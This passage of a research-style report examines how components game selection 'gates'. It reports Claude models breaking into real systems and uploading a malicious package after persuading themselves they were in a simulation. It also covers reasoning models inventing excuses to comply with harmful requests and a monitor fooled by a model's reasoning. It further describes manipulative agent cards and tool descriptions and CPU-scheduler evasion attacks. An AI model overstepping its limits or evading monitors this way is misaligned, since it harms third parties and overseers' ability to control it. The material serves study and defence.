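An agent can also delegate work to another agent. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, each agent publishes an *agent card* that describes its skills. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares this to the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. The delegating agent sees the advertised skills but not how reliable the other agent really is. Errors accumulate along a chain. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85³).

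Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose between agents for 106 flight bookings. Both models chose the agent with the more positively worded card about 98% of the time. But the other agent's card had a negative tone, so avoiding that agent may have been sensible. When the two cards were similar in tone, the models still chose the agent with the more positive card 84% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test covered only one task.

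Manipulative cards exist outside the laboratory but appear to be rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 to be harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction to recommend its agent above others for cryptocurrency analysis. The reviewers read only the cards, so they would have judged an agent with a modest description to be harmless even if its behaviour was harmful.

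### Being chosen and having access

The harm a tool causes depends on what it can do once chosen, as well as on how often an agent chooses it. An overpriced weather service with no access to private data harms users roughly in proportion to its share of the requests, but a tool that can copy private files may do its harm in a single use.

If a user makes ten requests, each with an independent 20% chance that the agent picks a malicious tool, the chance that it picks the tool at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Promotional wording that raised the 20% to 80% would make this almost certain, but the user was already likely to be exposed. If 1,000 people make one request each, the same change raises the number exposed from about 200 to about 800. The wording affects how many people use the tool, and the tool's access determines how much each can lose, so the total harm depends on the product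 of the two.

Access is often broad. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, agents read, created and changed files without asking the user, although they asked before deleting files or running code. Dai and colleagues point out that an agent sees only the message a tool returns. A tool could give a correct weather forecast while doing something else that the agent cannot detect.

Shen and colleagues describe an incident from early 2025 in which attackers put malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When a developer's assistant read one of these files, the text redirected it to another tool, which the assistant used to send out data from private repositories. The attackers didn't need to supply a tool, because the assistant already had access to the private data.

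### Defences and what they cost

Sneh and colleagues had the agent's model rewrite every tool description in an objective style before choosing a tool. Against the fixed praise, this cut the promoted tool's share from 89% to 23% on Grok 3 Mini and from 69% to 30% on DeepSeek. It was less effective against the tailored text, cutting the share from 82% to 49% on DeepSeek and from 74% to 63% on gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers revised the tailored text with the defence in place, the share rose again to 60% on DeepSeek and 68% on gpt-oss-20b.

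The effect may remain partly because the rewriting left the tools' names unchanged, and Sneh and colleagues found that names have a strong influence. Rewriting also requires extra work from a model and might remove useful details. Their experiment couldn't measure that loss, because all five tools suited the task.

A registry, the public directory in which agents find tools, could instead ask authors to fill in standard fields, such as the largest file a tool accepts. In Haochuan Wang's tests, replacing prose that praised the tool with such fields raised nano's correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88%. Nano already scored 84% with prose that contained no praise, so most of the benefit came from weakening the praise. Someone still has to check that the fields are true. Labelling a tool as sponsored reduced its appeal by 26–34 points for four of five models, but a general warning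 to the agent affected only one model. Registries should also shuffle their lists, since both small models chose the first of two identical listings about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

A tool's track record is harder to inflate than its description. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish which data each tool returns, though they didn't test this. In *GRETEL*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had an agent try the shortlisted tools in an isolated environment before choosing, which raised the pass rate on a standard benchmark from 69% to 83%. Trials take time and are awkward for tools that send emails or make payments. An author can also change a tool after it has passed.

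A track record may not carry over to other kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. For a security audit, a newcomer with 30 expert-checked audits might be a better choice. Choosing tools by track record could also create a self-reinforcing loop like the one in router training. A new tool can't build a record if agents choose only tools that already have one, so some requests would have to go to untested tools.

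A registry can have a language model screen descriptions before agents see them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models on the 310 real cards, 28 of which the reviewers had judged suspicious or malicious.

| Screening model | Bad cards caught, of 28 | Harmless cards flagged, of 282 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

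A screen that catches every bad card is of little use if it also rejects nearly half of the honest ones. Even with GPT-5.5, more than a third of the flagged cards were harmless. Screening also depends on the text looking suspicious. The five detectors that Dai and colleagues tried caught at most about 4% of their optimised descriptions, and people found these descriptions no more suspicious than genuine ones. A digital signature can confirm who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true.

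**Permissions.** Limiting a tool to the access it needs, which security engineers call least privilege, works even if the agent chooses badly. A weather service that receives only the name of a city can't leak the user's email. But someone has to set the limits, and a limit that is too strict will block legitimate work. Asking the user to approve each action is more flexible, but people tire of the requests and may approve them without reading. The user may also see only the tool's own description, the same text that misled the agent.

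A tool's permissions don't restrict how its description can influence an agent. Guo and colleagues tested descriptions designed to change how an agent used a different, harmless tool. These succeeded in eight of ten runs with one tool and seven of ten with another. This can work even if the agent never chooses the malicious tool, because the host gives the model every description in advance. The harmless tool then acts with its own permissions, so the host also has to control which descriptions reach the model.

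## Language models that judge whether a situation is a test

A language model that reasons before it acts reads its own writing as well as text from outside, such as tool descriptions. Its own writing may include a judgement about its situation, such as whether the current task is a test or real use.

Developers want a model to behave the same way in a test as it does with customers, so nobody deliberately builds a gate that separates the two. But a model can learn to tell them apart, and if its behaviour depends on the difference, the distinction works as a gate. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, whether or not its output mentions the distinction or its behaviour changes.

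A language model may recognise a test without saying so or behaving differently, and researchers measure recognition, what the model says and how it behaves in different ways. If models do behave differently when they recognise a test, safety tests may stop predicting how they treat real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one advanced model because the model had remarked too often that it was being tested.

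### Finding the distinction inside a model

A *probe* is a simple check for whether a model's hidden state contains some piece of information. Heidari and colleagues made theirs as follows:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation.
2. For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state at the end of the test version from the hidden state at the end of the real-use version.
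3. They averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction v for each layer.
4. They scored new prompts by the dot product v·h, where h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like real use.

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real-use prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If three real-use prompts score 3, 5 and 6 and three test prompts score 1, 2 and 4, the real-use prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

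Heidari and colleagues used the probe to separate real ChatGPT conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. In all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters), the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. Picking each model's best layer overstates how well the probe works, and in some layers of the Olmo 3 models it did worse than chance. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, so the probe could be detecting only those differences. This is less likely because the two sides of each of the 16 pairs used to build the probe match in these respects.

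The developers of Olmo 3 publish versions of it from each stage of training, so Heidari and colleagues could check when the distinction appears. The probe already worked on the version trained only to predict text. Training on example answers sharpened the separation, and later stages hardly changed its direction. The model therefore seems to learn the distinction mostly as a by-product of these first two stages, without anyone rewarding it for spotting tests.

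Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) probed 35 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. The signal was strongest at a median of 46% of the way through the network. Later layers could use it, but a probe can't establish that they do.

Much of what looks like evaluation awareness is sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to label transcripts as tests or real use, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When they varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it called almost everything in exam format a test. Anyone who can reword a prompt can influence a classifier that relies on format in this way.

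But a model can contain the information and still answer wrongly. On a related set of questions, rewording the prompts reduced Gemma's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe that Nayan and colleagues had trained on the original wording still separated the reworded prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

### Saying it and acting on it

Models rarely mention that they may be in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 score them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (a response that adapted to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The scores also correlated only weakly with the probe, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

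This comparison is limited because all of the prompts came from one test, with no real-use prompts to compare them with, and very few responses scored above 0. Under those conditions, a low correlation was likely even if models do sometimes mention a test because they have detected it.

*Steering* gives more direct evidence of cause. As the model writes, researchers replace its hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. When Heidari and colleagues pushed single layers towards the test side, the average score for mentioning a test rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo 3 model and 0.2 in the larger one. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes wrote nothing. A model that writes more about tests may not treat the task differently.

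Nayan and colleagues also measured how steering affected behaviour. Steering one layer barely affected how well three models labelled transcripts, changing AUROC by at most 0.017. Steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once reduced AUROC by up to 0.123. It also raised or lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, depending on the sign of the steering. Steering along random directions had no such effects. This is good evidence that the distinction can work as a gate in that model. The evidence that the number of layers made the difference is weaker, because the one-layer and three-layer experiments used different models.

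Pushing Llama towards "test" made it less safe, which is the opposite of the usual fear that a model will behave well in tests and badly in real use. A possible reason is that "this is a test" can mean either that someone is watching, which is a reason to be careful, or that nothing here is real, which is a reason not to bother.

Experiments with prompt wording fit this explanation. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with harmful requests 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, though most models changed much less. The results suggest that telling a model its situation is not real is more dangerous than telling it the situation is real, though the effect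 may differ when a model works this out for itself.

### Reasoning that relabels a request

A reasoning model can supply such a label itself. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from training on mathematics, science or code. Asked for help with stealing customers' card details, one of these models suggested, with no evidence in the request, that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, and then helped. Other common justifications were that the question was hypothetical, fictional or for research. Yong and Bach call it *self-jailbreaking* when a model reasons its way past its safety training although the user has not tried to trick it.

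The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before the reasoning training, and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Roughly 20–60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning with at least one such excuse, so self-jailbreaking is only part of the explanation. At least in s1.1, the excuses don't seem to be copied from the training data, since Yong and Bach found none of the most frequent phrases in its 1,000 reasoning examples.

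The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the same reasoning also identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly labelled them unsafe 95–99% of the time.

Yong and Bach tested what the excuses do by stopping s1.1 at each one and having it write a different sentence in the same place. They then measured how far each version moved the hidden state along two directions, one for complying and one for perceiving harm.

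| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the excuse was the same, so the excuse must have caused the difference. When Yong and Bach pushed the model's hidden state back towards perceiving harm, the model refused more often. In this report's terms, the model generated part of its own gating signal.

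The experiment doesn't establish why the model wrote the excuse. Reasoning training had made s1.1 much more inclined to comply by the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. The excuse may therefore have strengthened an existing inclination.

Yong and Bach remedied this by adding only 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 original training examples. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss in mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model no longer acted on it.

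### Claude models that took the real internet for a simulation

A model's wrong judgement about its whole environment can affect hundreds of actions, as it did in several of Anthropic's own tests, whereas an excuse about a user affects one answer.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was working on a cybersecurity exercise to find hidden data on a fictional target. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had blamed a "false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

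In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 planned to put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. According to The Decoder, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Its evidence included the 2026 date and security certificates from authorities it didn't recognise. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

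Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognized this for only 1% of them.

The large gap could come from bias, but it could also come from a difference in context. The separate copies saw each result without the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. A model that starts with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret the same evidence differently. Anthropic also points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

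Suppose, for illustration, that 999 of every 1,000 environments a model encounters are simulated, and it then sees a sign that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the model should still be about 91% sure that it is in a simulation. A second, independent sign of the same strength should reduce this to about 9%. A model with a strong initial assumption can reasonably ignore one clue, but not dozens, unless a single explanation covers them all. A second model in the incidents, an unreleased research model, settled on such an explanation when it concluded that someone had built a replica of the entire internet.

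Other results are harder to explain by a reasonable starting assumption. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to nearly zero, although the model kept receiving signs that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

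The model's own recent activity seems to have mattered too. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave all systems outside the task alone, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. This resembles component B in the first section, whose past activity counted as a reason to stay active.

### Does the label control the behaviour?

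Relabelling a situation matters only if behaviour depends on the label. Anthropic tested whether it does by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue them.

| Model | Edit | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Almost none |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was real | Stopped using the original route to upload the package |
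| Research model | Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | Backed off in 100% of runs, compared with 5.5% without the edit |
| Research model | Reasoning begins by stating that it is a simulation | Backed off in 0% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Almost none |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Continued in 23% of runs, compared with 69% without the edit |

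Just before committing to its plan, Mythos 5 said that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without the stronger signs and 88% with them. It went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. In one of these, it noted that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and continued. Even after the plain statement, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

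The research model's behaviour depended on whether it judged the situation to be real or simulated. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it stopped attacking one target after recognising the name of a real company. Even so, its reading of the evidence was biased towards a simulation. It took 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model took 66% of the same observations that way. When Anthropic replayed this period of deliberation, the model again decided that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

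Claude Opus 4.7 classified the situation differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional one. It therefore responded strongly to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the company was real. A developer monitoring only whether Opus 4.7 could tell real systems from simulated ones would have found nothing wrong.

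Mythos 5 is the most alarming of the three, but the research model is the better candidate for internal takeover, because its label controlled whether the attack continued and its reasoning favoured the label that allowed it to. Mythos 5 mostly kept pursuing the task whichever label its reasoning arrived at, so the label may have had little effect on what it did.

### Later incidents

A model can overstep even without a wrong label. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

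Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder cases and sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool

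Most of these categories describe a model getting past an obstacle, which it might do whatever it believed about the site, and none is about mistaking a real website for part of a test. The form is the most ambiguous category. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 left the name and contact fields empty when it sent a police department a homicide tip that began "I may have information regarding this case". The model may have treated the form as an exercise, but the wording of the tip doesn't show whether it did.

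### What the written reasoning may leave out

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, each model was trying to finish its assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had other goals or tried to evade oversight, so the incidents are not evidence of a goal that protects itself.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it made a choice, though. Anthropic notes that language models sometimes omit some of their thinking from it. A model could therefore relabel a situation without any trace in its written reasoning, and a suspicious sentence there may not have caused the choice.

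Mythos 5's answers under questioning were also unreliable. When an answer allowed for some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why the model was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model reversed its answer and responded that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic examined the model's hidden states in the Mythos 5 incident with a tool that translates them into ordinary sentences. The model's written reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 points, and at 44 of these the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can contain fabrications.

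### Telling a mistake from a motivated one

A convenient label can have several innocent explanations. The model may have made an ordinary error, as people do when two websites look alike. The prompt may have been unclear. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, it wrongly ruled out internet access and didn't list which systems were in scope. The model may also be imitating its training text, which contains many examples of people persuading themselves of what suits them.

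Training can also lead a model to use a convenient label habitually. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was simulated, which it was. This habit became less common during training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently, but Mythos 5 still showed it more than most of Anthropic's other recent models.

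An honest mistake about whether a situation is a test should depend only on the evidence, while a motivated one should also depend on what the label allows the model to do.

| Change to the situation | If the mistake is honest | If it is motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fresh copy the same instructions and evidence, but no history of its own actions | It makes the same mistake | It makes the mistake less often |
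| Arrange the task so that it can continue only if the environment is real | The label stays the same | The label switches to "real" |
| Offer an acceptable way to give up | The label stays the same | The model says "simulation" less often |

The second test would be the most informative because it keeps the evidence the same and reverses the motive. A model that merely expects simulations would still conclude that it was in one, even when that conclusion was inconvenient.

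Anthropic ran something close to the third test on the research model. It added an instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then stopped every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. This suggests that it wasn't strongly disposed to attack other systems and had carried on partly because it had no explicit option to stop. But Anthropic didn't measure whether the model became more accurate about the internet, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

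When the incidents were repeated in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Such runs can measure how a model behaves once it has decided that nothing is real, but not how often it would wrongly decide this on the real internet.

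### Making the label matter less

Self-jailbreaking became much less harmful once models' excuses no longer led them to comply, and the same approach may help when a model believes it is in a simulation. A model that avoids reckless actions even when it thinks they are harmless doesn't need to judge its surroundings perfectly. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

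Outside checks can fail if they rely on the model's own label for the situation. Anthropic checked the Mythos 5 transcript with a monitor, a second language model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5's reasoning described the situation as a simulation, so the monitor treated the actions as having no real consequences. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results.

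However, hiding the reasoning from every monitor would discard useful evidence. The same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Using two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, would keep both kinds of evidence, and a disagreement between them would be a reason to look more closely.

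## Programs that gamed the operating system's scheduler

Researchers still can't say exactly why a language model classified its situation as a simulation. An operating system's scheduler is a much simpler gate. Engineers can read its code and time the programs it controls to a fraction of a millisecond, so they know exactly how some programs manipulated it.

A computer usually has more programs ready to run than processor cores to run them on, so the operating system's scheduler switches between them many times a second. Many schedulers favour programs that look interactive, meaning that they use the processor briefly and then pause, as a text editor does while it waits for the next key. They do this because a short delay is annoying in an editor but hardly matters to a calculation that takes an hour. The scheduler is the gate and each program is a component. The gating signal is the record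 of when each program ran and paused, which the programs produce through their own behaviour.

### Five rules and a loophole

Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2023), in *Scheduling*, a chapter of the textbook *Operating Systems: Three Easy Pieces*, explain a design called the *multi-level feedback queue*. It dates from 1962, and versions of it run in Windows, Solaris and systems descended from BSD Unix. The scheduler can't know in advance how long a program will need, so it keeps several queues with different priorities and moves programs between them according to their behaviour. A simple version has five rules:

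1. A program in a higher queue runs before any program in a lower one.
2. Programs in the same queue take turns.
3. A new program starts in the top queue.
4. A program that uses up its allowance, say 10 milliseconds, moves down one queue. A program that pauses sooner stays in its queue and gets a fresh allowance.
5. At regular intervals, every program returns to the top queue.

With three queues, a long calculation reaches the bottom queue after running for 20 milliseconds, while an editor that needs 1 millisecond per keystroke stays in the top queue.

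Suppose a program calculates for 9.9 milliseconds, pauses for 0.1 milliseconds by requesting data from a file, and does this over and over. It never uses up its allowance, so it stays in the top queue. A program in the bottom queue that doesn't use this trick runs only during the pauses and gets 1% of the processor's time.

Rule 5 helps the honest program only a little. If every program returns to top priority once a second, roughly the default in Solaris, the honest program gets one full turn of 10 milliseconds before its priority drops. It also gets 0.1 milliseconds in each of the 99 remaining cycles. The total is about 20 milliseconds, or 2% of the second.

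The fix is to change Rule 4 so that the scheduler adds up all the time a program uses in a queue, however often it pauses. After its first burst, the gaming program has only 0.1 milliseconds of its allowance left, so it soon drops to the bottom queue. There it takes turns with the ordinary calculation and gets about half of the processor's time.

This works because a pause no longer erases the record of how much time the program has used. The program still decides when to pause, but its priority now depends on that total. It can keep the total low only by using less time, which is the behaviour the rule is supposed to reward.

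The repaired rule also affects interactive programs that don't game the scheduler. After ten keystrokes, the editor has used 10 milliseconds and moves down a queue too. Rule 5 then has to move it back up, but the right interval between these moves is hard to choose. Calculations may starve if the interval is too long, but if it is too short, they spend so much time in the top queue that interactive programs may not get their proper share.

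### Hiding from the clock

The repaired rule depends on an accurate measure of how much time each program has used. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007), in *Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges*, found that most schedulers relied on a poor estimate. The operating system interrupted the processor at regular *ticks*, between 1 and 15 milliseconds apart, and attributed the whole interval to whichever program was running at that moment.

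This is accurate on average if a program's timing is unrelated to the ticks. With ticks 4 milliseconds apart, a program that runs for 1 millisecond at a random moment has a one in four chance of being there when the tick comes. It then pays for 4 milliseconds, so its average charge is the correct 1 millisecond. A program can avoid the charge altogether as follows:

1. It asks to sleep for zero time, and the system wakes it just after the next tick.
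2. It calculates while checking the processor's cycle counter, a very fine clock that ordinary programs can read.
3. Shortly before the next tick, it goes back to step 1.

The system never counts this program's CPU time against it, so it gives the program a high priority. Instead, it counts that time against whichever program is running when the clock tick comes.

Tsafrir and colleagues tested this on Linux 2.6 with a cheating program set to take 80% of the processor and an honest one that would use as much as it could get. The cheater got 80.3% and the honest program 19.7%. A standard monitoring tool listed the honest program as using 99.3% and the cheater as using nothing. Adding more honest programs didn't reduce the cheater's share, and the attack needed no administrator privileges.

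They had first seen the effect by accident. A film player woke at each tick to show the next frame, which set off work in the program that draws the screen. That program usually finished before the next tick, and the system recorded only 2% of the processor time it used. Nobody had designed either program to cheat, but as with component B in the first section, a program can gain from a fault in a gate without being designed to.

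People had discussed the weakness in public long before 2007, though Tsafrir and colleagues knew of no published account of the attack. They credit Tsutomu Shimomura with using some of its ideas around 1980. Sears (1991) mentions in *deamon help*, a message to a Unix discussion group, that a program could use more than 80% of a system and be recorded as using 0%. According to a comment in the source code of NetBSD, a descendant of BSD Unix, the system randomises its accounting clock where the hardware allows, to stop an "adversary" from pausing just before its turn ends. Even so, when the 2007 paper came out, green (2007) told other NetBSD developers in *Secretly monopolizing the CPU w/o superuser privileges?* that their system seemed to be affected.

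### Why exact measurement wasn't enough

Tsafrir and colleagues examined seven combinations of operating system and scheduler, and six were vulnerable. The exception was Mac OS X, which set its timer separately for each event instead of using regular ticks. Its designers did this for other reasons, such as saving power, so the immunity was a side effect. The table shows how the other six differed.

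| System | Kept an exact record of use | Scheduler used that record | Gave extra favour to programs that paused often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.4 | No | – | No |
| FreeBSD, older scheduler | No | – | No |
| Solaris | Yes | No | No |
| Windows XP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linux 2.6 | No | – | Yes |
| FreeBSD, newer scheduler | No | – | Yes |

Some of these systems had partial defences. FreeBSD measured programs' CPU use with a different clock from the one that woke them, but both clocks came from the same timer and lined up every second, so a cheating program could predict the next measurement. Windows XP deducted a third of a tick from a program's allowance whenever it woke from a pause, but the pause also restored the full allowance, which is the same mistake as in the original Rule 4.

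Tsafrir and colleagues wrote a patch for Linux 2.6 that reads the cycle counter whenever the processor switches programs. The scheduler then had an exact measure of how long the cheating program had run, but the program still got 80.3% of the processor's time.

The cheater succeeded because of the extra favour shown in the last column of the table. Linux 2.6 classed programs that paused often as interactive and let them continue after they had used up their allowance, unless this starved other programs for too long. The cheater paused at every tick, so it counted as interactive. Other programs ran during its pauses, so they never counted as starved. The accurate record made no difference because the scheduler overrode it for programs that paused often, which the cheater could do with almost no effort.

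When Tsafrir and colleagues removed the line of code that granted this exception, the cheater got 50.02% of the processor's time and the honest program got 49.97%. Each had an allowance of 100 milliseconds. The cheater still went first and used up its allowance in about 125 milliseconds, during which the honest program ran for 25. The honest program then ran alone for the 75 milliseconds left in its allowance.

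### The same attack on rented computers

A cloud company can run several customers' *virtual machines*, each with its own operating system, on one physical computer. A program called a hypervisor shares the processor among them. In *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2011), Zhou, Goel and colleagues found the same weakness in Xen, a widely used hypervisor that measured each virtual machine's processor use at ticks 10 milliseconds apart.

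The attack closely resembles the textbook example. A virtual machine that ran for 9.8 milliseconds at a time got 98% of a core. With longer runs, small timing errors often left it still running when the tick occurred, and its share fell to about 21%, less than the 33.3% it would have had without the attack. On Amazon's cloud service, the attack evaded a limit of about 40% of a core and reached 85%. It used only idle time there, because Amazon's modified version of Xen protected the other customers. Amazon has since fixed the fault.

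Zhou and colleagues say that to prevent such attacks in general, a pause must never reduce a program's measured use by more than its own length. Under the original Rule 4, a pause of 0.1 milliseconds erased 9.9 milliseconds of use. In Xen, a program could avoid a 10-millisecond charge by pausing for 0.2 milliseconds.

Exact timing meets this condition, and sampling at random moments can too. If the sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 10-millisecond interval, a program that pauses for 0.2 milliseconds has a 2% chance of avoiding the 10-millisecond charge, which saves it 0.2 milliseconds on average. Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches with six virtual machines on two cores, so a fair share was again 33.3% of a core.

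| How the scheduler measured use | Attacker's share of a core | Added processor load |
|---|---|---|
| Sample every 10 ms | 85.6% | – |
| Exact timing | 32.9% | 0.50% |
| One sample at a random moment in each 10 ms | 33.1% | 0.44% |
| Samples at random intervals averaging about 10 ms | 33.0% | 0.04% |

Tsafrir and colleagues had rejected random sampling because of its overhead and complexity, but these figures suggest that the overhead is small. They also worried that an attacker might predict the random numbers. Taking one sample in each interval has a further weakness if the attacker can detect when the sample is taken. If an attacker has run for the first 5 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond interval without being sampled, the sample must come in the next 5, and the attacker can avoid being charged for the whole interval by pausing until it ends.

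### What later schedulers changed

Russinovich explains in *Inside the Windows Vista Kernel* that Vista's scheduler counted processor cycles instead of ticks. Vista still used ticks to calculate the processor time it displayed to users, so a program could use millions of cycles without appearing to use any. Tsafrir and colleagues had concluded that exact counting would barely have helped Windows XP, because XP also favoured programs that paused. So counting cycles may not have been enough to stop the attack on Vista either.

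Vista also lets media players register for higher priority instead of relying only on how they use the processor. When other programs are waiting for the processor, registered programs get this priority for at most 8 of every 10 milliseconds. A program that registered falsely could presumably still gain a lot of processor time, but not all of it.

Linux replaced its scheduler in version 2.6.23. According to *CFS Scheduler*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the new one measured processor use in nanoseconds and always tried to run the program that had run least so far. The documentation says that it had "no heuristics whatsoever" and that known attacks on the old scheduler's heuristics no longer worked. This slightly overstates the change, because a program could still gain a small advantage by pausing. Huschle (2024), in *sched/eevdf*, notes that the scheduler deducted some time from the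 recorded running time of a program that had just woken.

In July 2007, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, opened a report on the weakness in the older versions (Holtmann, 2007, *CVE-2007-3719 kernel*). It closed the report in December 2010, marking the weakness as one it would not fix.

The current Linux scheduler, which began to replace CFS in version 6.6, keeps a balance called *lag* for each program. The Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler* explains that a program with positive lag is owed time, while one with negative lag has used more than its share and must wait. Suppose two programs compete for 10 milliseconds, and one runs for 9.9 of them. Its fair share was 5, so its lag is −4.9 milliseconds.

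The scheduler shouldn't penalize the program for this forever, since a program that has slept for an hour hasn't used any processor time recently. But if a pause cleared the debt at once, the loophole in the original Rule 4 would return. Zijlstra (2024), in *sched/fair*, a change to the Linux source code, warns that a program could "game the system" by sleeping very briefly at the end of its turn. Zijlstra therefore leaves a program that owes time in the queue while it sleeps. In the example, its debt reaches zero only after the other program has run for another 9.8 milliseconds. Because the debt is to other programs and shrinks only when they run, letting it fade with time wouldn't work.

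### What the repairs relied on

The exact methods relied on the cycle counter, a clock that any program could read but not change. The cheating programs used it to time their pauses. But the kernel took its own readings and kept the totals where ordinary programs couldn't alter them. Such protection from tampering is one of the requirements for a reference monitor in computer security.

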